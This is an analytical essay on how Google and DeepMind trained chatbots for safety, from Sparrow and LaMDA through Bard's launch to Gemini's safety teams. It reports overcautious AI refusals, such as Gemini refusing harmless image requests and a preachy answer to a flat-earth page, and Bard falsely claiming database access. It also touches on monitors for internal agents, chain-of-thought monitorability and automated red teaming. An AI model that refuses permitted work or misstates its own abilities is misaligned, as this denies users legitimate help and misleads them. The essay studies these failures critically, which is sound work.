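The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* argued instead that DeepMind gave up a lead, and that OpenAI's popularity and the investment that followed "could belong to DeepMind". It pointed out that Sparrow came first and could look things up online, which ChatGPT could not. The argument probably overrates Sparrow. DeepMind had trained it to answer factual questions, and a chatbot that refuses to write a rhyme seems unlikely to have caught on as ChatGPT did. Hassabis told Fulterer that the public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT had surprised him, so DeepMind probably didn't think it was giving up a popular product.

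The claim that DeepMind lost experience with real users is easier to defend. *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*, published before Gemini's launch, reported that Google was getting less user feedback on Gemini's quality than OpenAI got from its customers. The same would have been true of Sparrow, whose developers had only paid raters working on set tasks. Real users would have asked their own questions, including many that no rule covered, and Irving wanted more varied people to help shape the rules.

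A private beta would have offered much of that experience with much less risk than a public launch. DeepMind had good reasons not to open Sparrow to everyone in 2022, but none of the reasons it gave rules out a small, closely watched trial in 2023.

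## Why did Bard launch on LaMDA?

Google said it launched Bard on LaMDA because of the model's size, which doesn't explain why it chose LaMDA over Sparrow. The most likely reasons are that LaMDA's developers already worked for Google itself and that Google was in a hurry. LaMDA also had its own safety training, so choosing it over Sparrow didn't mean launching a chatbot without any.

### LaMDA's own safety training

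*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) appeared eight months before the Sparrow paper and described models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Half of the pretraining data came from public forum conversations, which contained both safe and unsafe replies for the models to imitate.

The researchers began by listing 22 things LaMDA should never say, under three headings: risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. They derived these safety objectives from Google's published AI Principles. Like Sparrow's rules, the objectives cover financial and medical advice. They also bar LaMDA from supporting or opposing political candidates.

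People then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, containing 48,000 turns. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three raters checked each reply against the objectives. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three cleared it on every objective.

The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, so the same model could write a reply and estimate whether raters would call it safe. For each message, LaMDA drafted several replies and the system discarded any whose safety estimate fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest with this formula:

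quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the chance that raters would give the reply that label. The researchers used another 6,400 conversations to train the model to make these estimates.

Suppose a user asks whether to move a whole pension into one company's shares. With invented numbers, a draft that recommends the shares might score 4.2 for quality, and a draft that declines only 3.3. If the safety threshold is 0.8 and the first draft's safety estimate is 0.3, LaMDA discards it and shows the second. LaMDA rejects a reply that fails the safety check however high its quality, whereas Sparrow's formula could select a popular reply even when it almost certainly broke a rule. But LaMDA's filter works only if the safety estimate is right.

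The researchers also used these estimates to score 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned LaMDA on the 800,000 that looked safe and good. Unlike the filter, which only affected which replies users saw, this fine-tuning changed how the model wrote.

LaMDA checked facts in a separate step. It drafted an answer, sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrote the draft using the results. To train it to do this, the researchers had people look up the claims in LaMDA's drafts and correct them, which produced 40,000 turns of examples. They collected another 9,000 turns labeled for whether LaMDA had carried out the step correctly.

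One user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. Its first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibition. After searching, LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned her work in Japanese flower arrangement instead, with a link.

Thoppilan and colleagues measured safety on 1,458 turns of provocative conversation and groundedness on 784 turns. Groundedness is the share of replies making factual claims that an authoritative source supports.

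| Model size | Safe replies, pretrained only | Safe replies, fine-tuned | Groundedness, pretrained only | Groundedness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%, using labelled data that amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. Making the model bigger improved safety much less. The fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters gave fewer unsafe replies than the pretrained one with 137 billion.

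The 4.8% figure doesn't show that LaMDA was safer than Sparrow, which broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. LaMDA's figure is the share of single replies that were unsafe. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation had an independent 4.8% chance of being unsafe, about 39% of such conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The two teams also used different rules and testers.

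Groundedness was still a weak point, as more than a quarter of the largest model's factual replies had no authoritative support. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly denied twice that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then claimed he had brought back moon rocks.

### How the two methods differed

| | LaMDA | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 137 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
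| Written rules | 22 items under three headings | 23 short rules |
| Safety data | 8,000 conversations, some adversarial | 14,576 adversarial conversations |
| What the model predicts | One overall safety label | Whether a reply keeps each named rule |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Choosing a reply | Discard unsafe drafts, then rank by quality | Combine preference and rule scores |
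| Outside information | Draft first, then search and rewrite | Search first, then write |

LaMDA's main disadvantage was its single safety label. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that it left little room to separate the objectives or weight some more heavily. If LaMDA gave too much medical advice, its developers could raise the threshold for everything but not tighten that one rule alone. Sparrow scored each rule separately, which made such an adjustment possible in principle.

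Both teams thought their work needed more development before the public used it. Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA "just a recipe" from which developers might eventually make production versions. They recruited people only in the United States and found that most of their adversarial testers could uncover common problems but not rare ones. Glaese and colleagues gave a similar warning about Sparrow's rules, so the researchers' caution can't explain why Google released a chatbot based on one system and not the other.

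### From the alarm to the launch

ChatGPT's sudden popularity worried Google's employees, who asked at an all-hands meeting whether the company was losing its edge in AI. Jeff Dean, then its AI chief, told them that wrong answers posed more "reputational risk" to the company than to a small startup, so Google was moving more conservatively, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023). He also hinted that Google might release similar products in 2023.

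Even so, Google's priorities changed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Someone in management declared a "code red" in December and told employees to shift time and resources to AI, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, insisted that he hadn't declared it. Google also created a faster review process for AI projects. Pichai moved several teams onto AI products, and the company planned to present 20 such products in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

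Quartz, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told WIRED that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

By late January 2023, Google employees were testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. It had replaced Meena, a chatbot that Google had launched internally and then discontinued. Staff also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. On one riddle about mothers, fathers and newborn babies in a room, only LaMDA counted the people correctly. But when a tester asked Apprentice Bard whether Google would lay off more staff, it claimed to have "data base access" and predicted that further layoffs in 2023 were unlikely.

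Pichai announced Bard on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. "Trusted testers" got access first, and he promised a wider release in the following weeks. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) suggested that people might use Bard to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old.

Bard soon embarrassed Google with a wrong answer in a promotional video. It credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although astronomers had photographed one in 2004. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the error. Users could not easily spot such a mistake because the answer was fluent and mostly plausible.

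Google then tried to lower expectations of Bard's factual accuracy. In early March, the head of Bard reassured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Around mid-March, employees began testing a larger version called "Big Bard", according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*.

On 21 March 2023, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and United Kingdom through a waiting list. *Try Bard and share your feedback* described the model as "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and promised newer models later. Google (2023) also admitted that Bard could present false information confidently, giving an example in which Bard was asked for easy indoor plants and got the scientific name of the ZZ plant wrong.

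The public used Bard on LaMDA for about seven weeks at most, because Google moved it to PaLM 2, a newer language model, on 10 May. Google then moved Bard to Gemini Pro on 6 December.

### Why Google chose a small model

In his February announcement, Pichai said the lightweight LaMDA needed much less computing power than the full model, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. Google would combine that feedback with internal testing to improve safety and accuracy.

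LaMDA's published sizes support this reasoning. The 137-billion-parameter model is about 17 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter one, and the computing needed for each reply rises roughly in line with size. Bard also drafted several replies to each message, which multiplied the computing needed. Pichai didn't say how many parameters the lightweight version had, so nobody outside Google can calculate how much computing it saved.

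He gave a second reason at the end of March, on The New York Times's "Hard Fork" podcast. AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot* reported that Google wanted to see what people would ask, because this was its first such release. He said, "We put one of our smaller models out there," and "we were careful." He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars and confirmed that Google had more capable models.

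The two reasons are compatible, but the second deserves some suspicion. Bard had just received lukewarm reviews, and claiming caution was more flattering than admitting that Google had released a weak model. However, Google had called Bard an experiment from the start, so his March account was at least consistent with its earlier statements.

A smaller model wasn't necessarily safer. In Thoppilan and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave slightly more unsafe replies than the largest model, and its groundedness score was almost nine points lower. If Bard's version performed like one of the smaller published models, it would have been only a little worse than the largest on that safety measure but considerably worse on factual support. That would fit Bard's early reputation for errors, though Google may have improved the model since 2022.

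### Why LaMDA and not Sparrow

Google said it launched Bard on a small version of LaMDA to save computing power. That explains the model's size but not why Google chose LaMDA over Sparrow. Sparrow had 70 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest LaMDA, and DeepMind could presumably have applied the same training to a smaller model.

The division of work inside the company is a better explanation. In an internal memo that CNBC viewed, Google asked the LaMDA team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT over other projects for the time being. The team already had a conversational model and used it for this urgent job. Google may never have chosen between LaMDA and Sparrow. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reported that Bard was based partly on technology that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of LaMDA's developers, had worked on at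 Google.

DeepMind was still a separate unit when Bard opened to the public. To build Bard on Sparrow, Google would have had to transfer the model and its training tools, or have DeepMind staff run part of a Google product. Hassabis was also still considering a private beta of Sparrow in January. The separation would have delayed a Bard built on Sparrow but not prevented it, because Google owned DeepMind and could have ordered the two groups to cooperate, as it did on Gemini soon afterwards.

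That delay mattered because time was short. LaMDA suited a quick launch, since its developers could make the chatbot stricter by raising the safety threshold without retraining it. Retraining was also quick, as the researchers had fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model in six hours on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Collecting new labels would take longer, but the team already had its own data and procedures for that. Together, the memo and the deadline are the strongest explanation for why Google used LaMDA.

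LaMDA also had a small advantage in public testing. In August 2022 Google had begun letting members of the public try it in an app called AI Test Kitchen, while only paid raters and researchers had tested Sparrow. This probably made LaMDA seem less risky, but it can't have mattered much, because the app offered only a few narrow demonstrations and people ask an open-ended chatbot many more kinds of question. Pichai also treated Bard as a first release.

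LaMDA may also have suited the intended product better. Pichai said on the podcast that Google had tried to steer users towards creative, collaborative requests. LaMDA's developers had trained it to give replies that raters found specific and interesting, whereas Sparrow had refused to write a short poem. However, no one at Google has publicly given this reason, and it fits poorly with Bard's first advertisement, which relied on a factual answer.

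### The safety review before launch

Some Google employees thought Bard was not ready. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Before Bard opened to the public in March, one tester called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

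LaMDA's written objectives covered this kind of answer, since they required the model to avoid health and safety claims, including claims about how dangerous an activity is. If the testers described Bard's replies accurately, either its filter missed some dangerous advice or the version they used didn't enforce that objective. LaMDA's good average scores on its 2022 safety test gave users limited protection against a wrong answer about diving.

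Bloomberg also described a change in Google's release standard. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group that reviewed products against the AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still required 100%. For fairness, meaning the reduction of bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

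In February, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. The following month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. According to people familiar with the matter, she overruled it, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

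Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then approved "a limited experimental launch" with further pretraining, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles, and Google maintained that responsible AI was a top priority.

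The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gennai disputed that she had made the decision alone, but she did not deny, in the statement Bloomberg quoted, that her reviewers had judged Bard unready. It's fairly safe to conclude that Google's leaders knew of serious internal objections and launched anyway. It's harder to tell whether they ignored or addressed those objections, because Gennai said the launch came with stronger safeguards but didn't list them or give test results from before and after they were added.

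Bloomberg's wider claim, that safety staff had lost influence, rests mostly on accounts from people who were unhappy with the company. They said managers had told them not to get in the way of new generative AI tools. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in certain sensitive areas and for some work at Google Cloud. Others at Google thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg published no comparative tests that could settle this disagreement.

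The reports make clear that a better training method would not have guaranteed a safer launch, because senior leaders made the final decision and were under pressure to release something. Sparrow could have faced the same pressure if Google had chosen it.

### DeepMind's part in the first Bard

Google's description of Bard closely matches LaMDA's method. *An overview of Bard* says that Bard drafted several replies, checked them against set safety parameters, and ranked the ones that passed by quality. The separate safety check suggests the method came from LaMDA rather than Sparrow, which combined quality and rule-following in one score. LaMDA's procedure was also published before Sparrow's.

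The overview also credits FLAN, Google's earlier work on fine-tuning language models with tasks written as instructions. Because the overview is undated and Bard changed models twice in 2023, it may not fully describe the version that opened in March.

In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues noted that their safety objectives were consistent with an overview of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. But they said they had derived the objectives from Google's AI Principles, so the reference shows that the two groups agreed about the dangers, not that Google took its rules from DeepMind.

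In his February announcement, Pichai mentioned DeepMind only as one of two Google groups advancing AI and credited no DeepMind safety method. Nothing in this public evidence indicates that the first Bard used Sparrow. DeepMind staff may still have advised the Bard team, or the team may have borrowed an idea from the Sparrow paper, which had been public for months. Hassabis later said the company had used Sparrow's lessons, but he may have meant in a later product.

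## Who trains Gemini to be safe?

In 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety group was responsible for training the current Gemini models to be safe. The laboratory's main researchers on severe and long-term risks worked in a neighbouring group, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). Anca Dragan headed the organisation that contained both. Research could pass between these groups much more easily than between the developers of Sparrow and Bard, who had worked in separate parts of Google. Even so, ASAT deliberately avoided most of Gemini's everyday safety problems until recently.

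### Neighbouring groups with different jobs

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described ASAT as the laboratory's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, the danger that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Some members worked on alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The team's Frontier Safety group tested models for dangerous capabilities. Dragan's organisation also included Voices of All in Alignment, which studied how to align models when people hold different values and viewpoints.

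ASAT's leaders were Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. One of its researchers estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, excluding everyone working on present-day safety.

Gemini Safety's work was less visible because Google DeepMind seldom published work such as the group's extensive automated red teaming. Most of the work was making existing techniques run reliably in a product, which provides little material for a research paper. Counting papers would therefore badly understate the group's contribution, and if Gemini Safety used a method from a colleague's paper, there could easily be no public record that it had done so.

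The groups' work overlapped. Several ASAT projects aimed at safety methods that could be tested immediately, and ASAT already had some influence over releases. It ran dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 and led Google's company-wide strategy for the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues considered the Gemini 1.5 tests good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They accepted the criticism that the framework contained no commitments, but replied that the science was too new to settle on best practices.

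None of this required ASAT to improve Gemini's ordinary answers. In 2024 one of its researchers defended that choice, arguing that most of the work needed to make current products safe had little to do with misalignment, the problem of an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. He guessed that doing only practical safety work would slow ASAT's research roughly tenfold. He still wanted to do some, because real systems reveal problems nobody would have thought of, and because the team needed experience for when it would eventually have to put its research into practice.

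### Why ASAT moved towards production

Two years later ASAT had changed its mind about how to balance Gemini's current priorities against research on future risks. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had historically "avoided working on things that were current-day priorities for Gemini" because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team had preferred more conceptual methods that it hoped would still work on systems far more intelligent than people.

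ASAT now has an area called Deep Alignment, whose researchers look for projects likely to carry over to future AI systems, then work with Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar called the area relatively new and one of the best examples of how ASAT was adapting to the "midgame", their word for the present stage of AI development.

Their main argument is that today's models are probably similar to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research. If so, a method that makes current Gemini models better aligned has a good chance of working on those systems too. This nearly reverses the old view that Gemini's current problems were poor analogies for later ones.

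They also suspect that early choices may have lasting effects. Their example is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Models learn in pretraining to reason mostly in language that people can read, which lets people and other AI systems monitor them. If developers trained this habit away in a current model because unreadable reasoning was slightly more efficient, later developers might find it hard to go back. A safety team that got involved only when the more dangerous systems arrived would be too late to influence that decision.

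Finally, there may not be much time. If a near-future Gemini model does the research that produces its successors, that model has to be aligned, whatever anyone learns about later ones. This argument would hold even if the resemblance argument were wrong, but it depends on a forecast about the speed of AI progress. Someone who expects decades of slow improvement would have less reason to accept it.

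The move shows a change in priorities more clearly than it shows results. Shah and Farquhar listed three pieces of Deep Alignment's research, including a study of which parts of post-training shape Gemini's safety, but did not say whether any of them had changed a released model. They did say that ASAT's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, helped build production safeguards against misuse. These safeguards use activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states. The team also worked with Google's security staff to add monitors to AI agents that the company uses internally, which protects Google but wouldn't be visible to customers.

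When Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, ASAT did much of the Frontier Safety work. By 2026, a very large number of teams across Google shared it. Shah and Farquhar believed the framework had helped Google start on safeguards well before it needed them. That mattered for the probes because installing them meant changing many parts of the system that runs Gemini. This is the team's assessment of its own work, but the engineering point is plausible because a research group can't make such changes alone.

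### The other teams involved

The people who do safety training carry out decisions that others have at least partly made. Google's policy staff write content rules, product teams decide what a chatbot is for, testers look for faults, and senior staff approve the launch. Google reorganised several of these groups during 2024.

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) says this would put the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams moved to Trust & Safety, the central department that deals with harmful content and abuse, where Google was also investing in AI testing. Google said the changes would clarify who was accountable for what.

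The Gemini app team followed to DeepMind in October. According to Digital Watch's *Google merges Gemini with DeepMind*, Sissie Hsiao, who had led the team, would report to Hassabis, and Pichai expected quicker feedback and better deployment of new models in the app. After these moves, DeepMind included the people who trained the models, the people who built the chatbot and many of those who studied the models' social effects.

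Google's Trust & Safety department stayed outside DeepMind. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the company draws on the department's long experience with abuse to protect both models and applications. Before a launch, staff also identify applications with risks large or unfamiliar enough to need special testing. A Content Adversarial Red Team tries to provoke harmful output. It had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025, and it completed more than 350 in 2025 alone, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A newer team tests agents and features that use a person's own data.

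A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models for launch, while applications go through separate reviews involving both central risk experts and forums for particular kinds of product. Google wrote that executives with expertise in responsible AI examine test results, safeguards and remaining risks before they decide. A higher-level AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on long-term questions but does not approve individual launches.

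The leadership changed again in August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from Hassabis. 9to5Google (2026) reported that he would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted him as saying that his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap, although he added that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He is therefore responsible for both Gemini's schedule and the researchers who might want to delay it.

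The record of who held the posts below him is less complete. In February 2026 Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust & Safety at Google, and Helen King, vice president for Responsibility at Google DeepMind, introduced that year's report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Shah and Farquhar signed the July 2026 summary of ASAT's work and named Neel Nanda as head of its language model interpretability team. They didn't say who led the wider organisation that Dragan headed in 2024, or who was running Gemini Safety.

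### From a written rule to a released model

Medical advice is a good test of how these groups fit together, because training failed to improve Sparrow's behaviour on its rule about medical advice. Suppose a person asks Gemini, "My blood pressure is normal now, so can I stop taking my tablets?" Saying yes would be a bad answer, and saying only that it can't discuss medicine would be useless. A good answer might explain that the tablets may be why the reading is normal, and that stopping some of them suddenly is dangerous, so the person should talk to a doctor first.

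Google described how it handled such questions in the first Gemini models, but left gaps at every step.

| Step | What Google has described | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Ungrounded medical advice is one of about 20 types of harm that the training covers | The exact wording used in training |
| Training data | Policy experts, engineers and language models write risky questions; people and models produce good answers | The medical examples, or how many there are |
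| Training | The model learns from the examples, then from human preferences | How much weight safety gets against helpfulness |
| Testing | A group outside the development team runs its own questions | The violation rate for medical advice, or the rate that would block a launch |
| Launch review | Senior staff see the results before release | What they decided about medical advice, and why |

Policy staff influence the model most directly through its training data. They wrote questions based on failures they had already seen, and Google used variants of its content policies to guide a language model as it revised answers. If the policy were vague about what "ungrounded" meant, the examples would presumably be inconsistent, and a reward model would learn the inconsistency.

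Developers use one set of test questions while they improve the model. A separate group keeps a second set hidden and tells them only its broad findings. Otherwise the developers could unintentionally train Gemini to handle the blood-pressure question and little else. Google wrote that the original Pro and Ultra models had the most room for improvement on medical advice and harassment. Google was frank to publish this, but it gave no number, so the weakness could be small or serious.

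For the first Gemini models, a responsible-development team at Google DeepMind assessed each model's likely benefits and harms, and an internal council reviewed the assessment. Google's AI Principles staff assessed the finished products separately. Google released the models with the medical weakness documented, and the app's privacy notice told people not to rely on its answers as medical advice. The reviewers evidently found this acceptable, but outsiders can't tell whether they first asked for more training or how close they came to refusing approval.

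Sparrow and Gemini were both weak on medical advice. This shared weakness suggests the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that Gemini's developers learned anything from Sparrow.

### Why the app and the developer version differ

The Gemini app and the developer API started from the same pretrained models, but Google post-trained them separately for each product. The API lets outside companies send requests to Gemini from their own software.

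In the app, Google knows roughly how people use Gemini. Members of the public may have long conversations with it or ask it to look up flights or hotels through Google's services. Google can train the model for these conversations and for a consistent tone. It also controls everything around the model, including the filters and the ranking of candidate replies, and adds extra protection for users under 18.

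Developers want Gemini for far more varied tasks. One might use it to sort customer emails, which involves no conversation. Another might build a writing tool for crime novelists, who need convincing threats from their villains. A model trained to steer every upsetting subject towards a helpline would be a nuisance to both. Google therefore gave developers some control. Its cloud service came with safety filters on at standard settings, and outside testers using the API could turn some of them down or off.

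Google's general argument for dividing responsibility this way was that a company that builds an application often has more control over how people use it than the company that supplied the model, and that the risk depends heavily on the application. The argument is sensible, but the division moves some of the burden onto developers who may have no safety staff. Google published guides for these developers and trained the API model itself against harmful requests, so the filters were not the only protection.

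The split affects how to read test results. Google tested the API models for harmful content with the filters off, to see how the models behaved by themselves, but tested the paid version of the app with its protections on. A low violation rate in the app might come from a well-trained model or a good filter.

### The image-generation failure of February 2024

Tuning a product can also make it worse, as Google found within weeks of adding image generation to its chatbot. People who asked for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some harmless requests, including ones for pictures of white people. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

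Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then responsible for the app, explained the failure publicly the next day. Google had wanted to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, and because people all over the world use the app, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people. That made sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog", which doesn't specify the person's appearance. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a historical scene or a person whose race the user had specified. Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated ordinary requests as sensitive.

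The second fault, over-refusal, is related to the first, since in both cases Google pushed the system towards a reasonable goal without enough examples of where to stop. The diversity tuning would have looked successful on a test set full of prompts for dog walkers and doctors. Only someone who asked for medieval kings or wartime soldiers would have found the problem, and red teamers looking for hateful or violent pictures may not have had much reason to try.

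Raghavan stressed that the app was a separate product from Google's underlying models, and that the images came from a different model, Imagen 2. He didn't say which team had done the tuning, or whether "tuning" meant further training or instructions added to users' requests, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. The app team was still outside Google DeepMind at the time, so the failure is better evidence of what can go wrong when a model is turned into a product than of the quality of the lab's safety research, about which it shows little.

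Google first switched the feature off. Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more thorough testing. Hassabis hoped to have images of people back within weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring them until late August, six months later. It restored them for paying users with a newer model, Imagen 3, and kept a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and on any pictures of children.

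Google moved the Responsible AI teams two months after the image failure and the app team eight months after it. Both moves fit Pichai's promise of structural changes, but Google gave accountability, feedback and speed as its reasons and did not present either move as a response to the failure.

### Should safety researchers work on the product?

ASAT's original distance from Gemini left it time for long-term research. Product work is urgent and never runs out, because users keep finding new ways to make a chatbot misbehave. A team that took on every such problem might never study a danger that is still some years away. ASAT has worked for years on debate between AI systems, for example, and most of its recent experiments remain unpublished. A product manager would have had trouble justifying that work, though it could matter a great deal for systems whose output people can no longer check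 unaided.

Distance from product development can also protect a researcher's judgement. People who have spent months getting a method into the next Gemini release will be reluctant to report that it doesn't work, and their managers will be even more reluctant to hear it just before a launch. Google guards against this by giving the hidden test questions to people outside the development team. But such independence has limits, as Google showed when it launched Bard over its reviewers' objections.

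However, research can drift when nobody has to use it, as ASAT's work on sparse autoencoders shows. These tools are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and they were a major focus of the team's interpretability research in 2024. Shah and Farquhar reported that the team then tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mainly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team now measures progress by whether a method helps with a concrete problem. Working on such problems earlier might have saved some of the effort spent on sparse autoencoders, although the team could hardly have known the tools would disappoint without first building good ones.

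Working with product teams gives safety researchers access to the most important models and a say in how they turn out. Outside academics can study a smaller open model, but they can't change Gemini's training data or install a probe in the system that serves it. An isolated team inside Google could do little more than publish its findings and hope the product teams used them. For example, if a readable chain of thought is worth preserving, someone has to argue for it while the engineers are still deciding how to train the next model.

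Gemini Safety's work rarely appeared in papers, and Shah and Farquhar said that most of ASAT's contributions to safeguards were also unpublished. As more researchers move towards production, a larger share of their work may reach users, but less of it may be published. That would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether Google's products use good safety research.

On balance, ASAT's change of direction seems right for research on training. Shah and Farquhar's argument from short timelines is hard to dismiss when Google releases stronger models only months apart, and a safety method can't protect anyone if it stays in the laboratory. The argument doesn't extend to testing and launch decisions, where distance from the product is an advantage. Google has kept some separation there through hidden test questions, outside evaluators and a Trust & Safety department that is separate from Google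 DeepMind, but the forum that approves new models is part of the laboratory that builds them.

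## What do the Gemini reports say about safety fine-tuning?

Google trained the first Gemini models for safety by showing them good answers to harmful requests, then rewarding the kinds of answers people preferred. By 2025 it had added AI judges that grade answers against written standards, AI attackers that look for faults, and training against malicious instructions hidden in emails. Google explained these methods fairly clearly in its technical reports, but it gave most results only as changes from an earlier model, so it is hard to tell how safe any one model was.

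### The first Gemini recipe

For Gemini 1.0, the Gemini Team collected requests likely to elicit each of roughly 20 types of harm from a model without safeguards. The team said in December 2023 that policy experts and engineers had written some of these requests by hand and that language models had generated others from keywords. In a later revision of *Gemini*, the team added automated red teaming, which finds requests that make the model break a policy.

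The team gave Gemini these requests and compared the answers side by side. When they found a weakness this way, they made new examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

People wrote some of those examples, and the team generated more with a method "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Gemini's principles were variants of Google's content policies, and the team chose different ones for different harms. For a question about an election, they told the model not to take sides. The method relied on a language model's ability to reason through an unfamiliar task without worked examples, an ability Kojima and colleagues had studied in 2022.

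Reinforcement learning came next, and the team cited Anthropic's earlier paper on training an assistant with human feedback. The team collected people's preferences between answers to harmful requests and added them to the data for the reward model. In December 2023 it said the reward model scored helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety separately and combined the scores in a weighted sum. The team also balanced examples where the right response was "I cannot help with that" against examples where it was a helpful answer.

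New kinds of harmful request appear constantly, and the Gemini team found it hard to respond both quickly and broadly. Engineers can add examples of a new trick within days, but the model may learn to recognise only that wording. The team therefore had models reason step by step about the policy that applies to a request. A policy against weapons instructions, for example, also covers phrasings that nobody has tried yet. For other languages, the team asked local experts for help, because hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States.

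### One request through the recipe

The Gemini Team published one real request with answers from before and after its safety work. The user asked for a credible-looking landing page for a website stating that the Earth is flat. The team didn't publish the steps in between, so the drafts and policy text below are invented.

1. A language model drafts an answer. It writes the page as requested, with a headline and a map.
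2. The developers' software adds policy text to the model's input, such as "Do not present disproven claims as fact. Suggest a useful alternative."
3. The model revises its draft. One version declines and explains why, and another offers a page that is obviously satire.
4. The model compares the versions against the policy text and picks one.
5. The developers pair that answer with the original request and use the pair for SFT.

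The training pairs presumably leave out the policy text, so the model would learn to give this kind of answer without being shown the policy.

In the published "before" answer, an earlier version of Bard running on PaLM 2 wrote the page, including a paragraph about a flat disc surrounded by a wall of ice. In the "after" answer, Gemini Pro called the project "ethically questionable", recommended scientific sources and explained how to make a satirical page recognisable. The team labelled this answer safer and more helpful. The comparison doesn't show how much the recipe contributed, because the two answers came from different models.

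The second answer is safer, but it is debatable whether it is more helpful, because it lectures the user instead of writing the page they asked for. Google later admitted that its models could sound "preachy". Its 2025 list of harmful content included bad medical advice but not false claims about science in general, so a model trained to the 2025 standards might well write the page.

### What Google reported about Gemini 1.0

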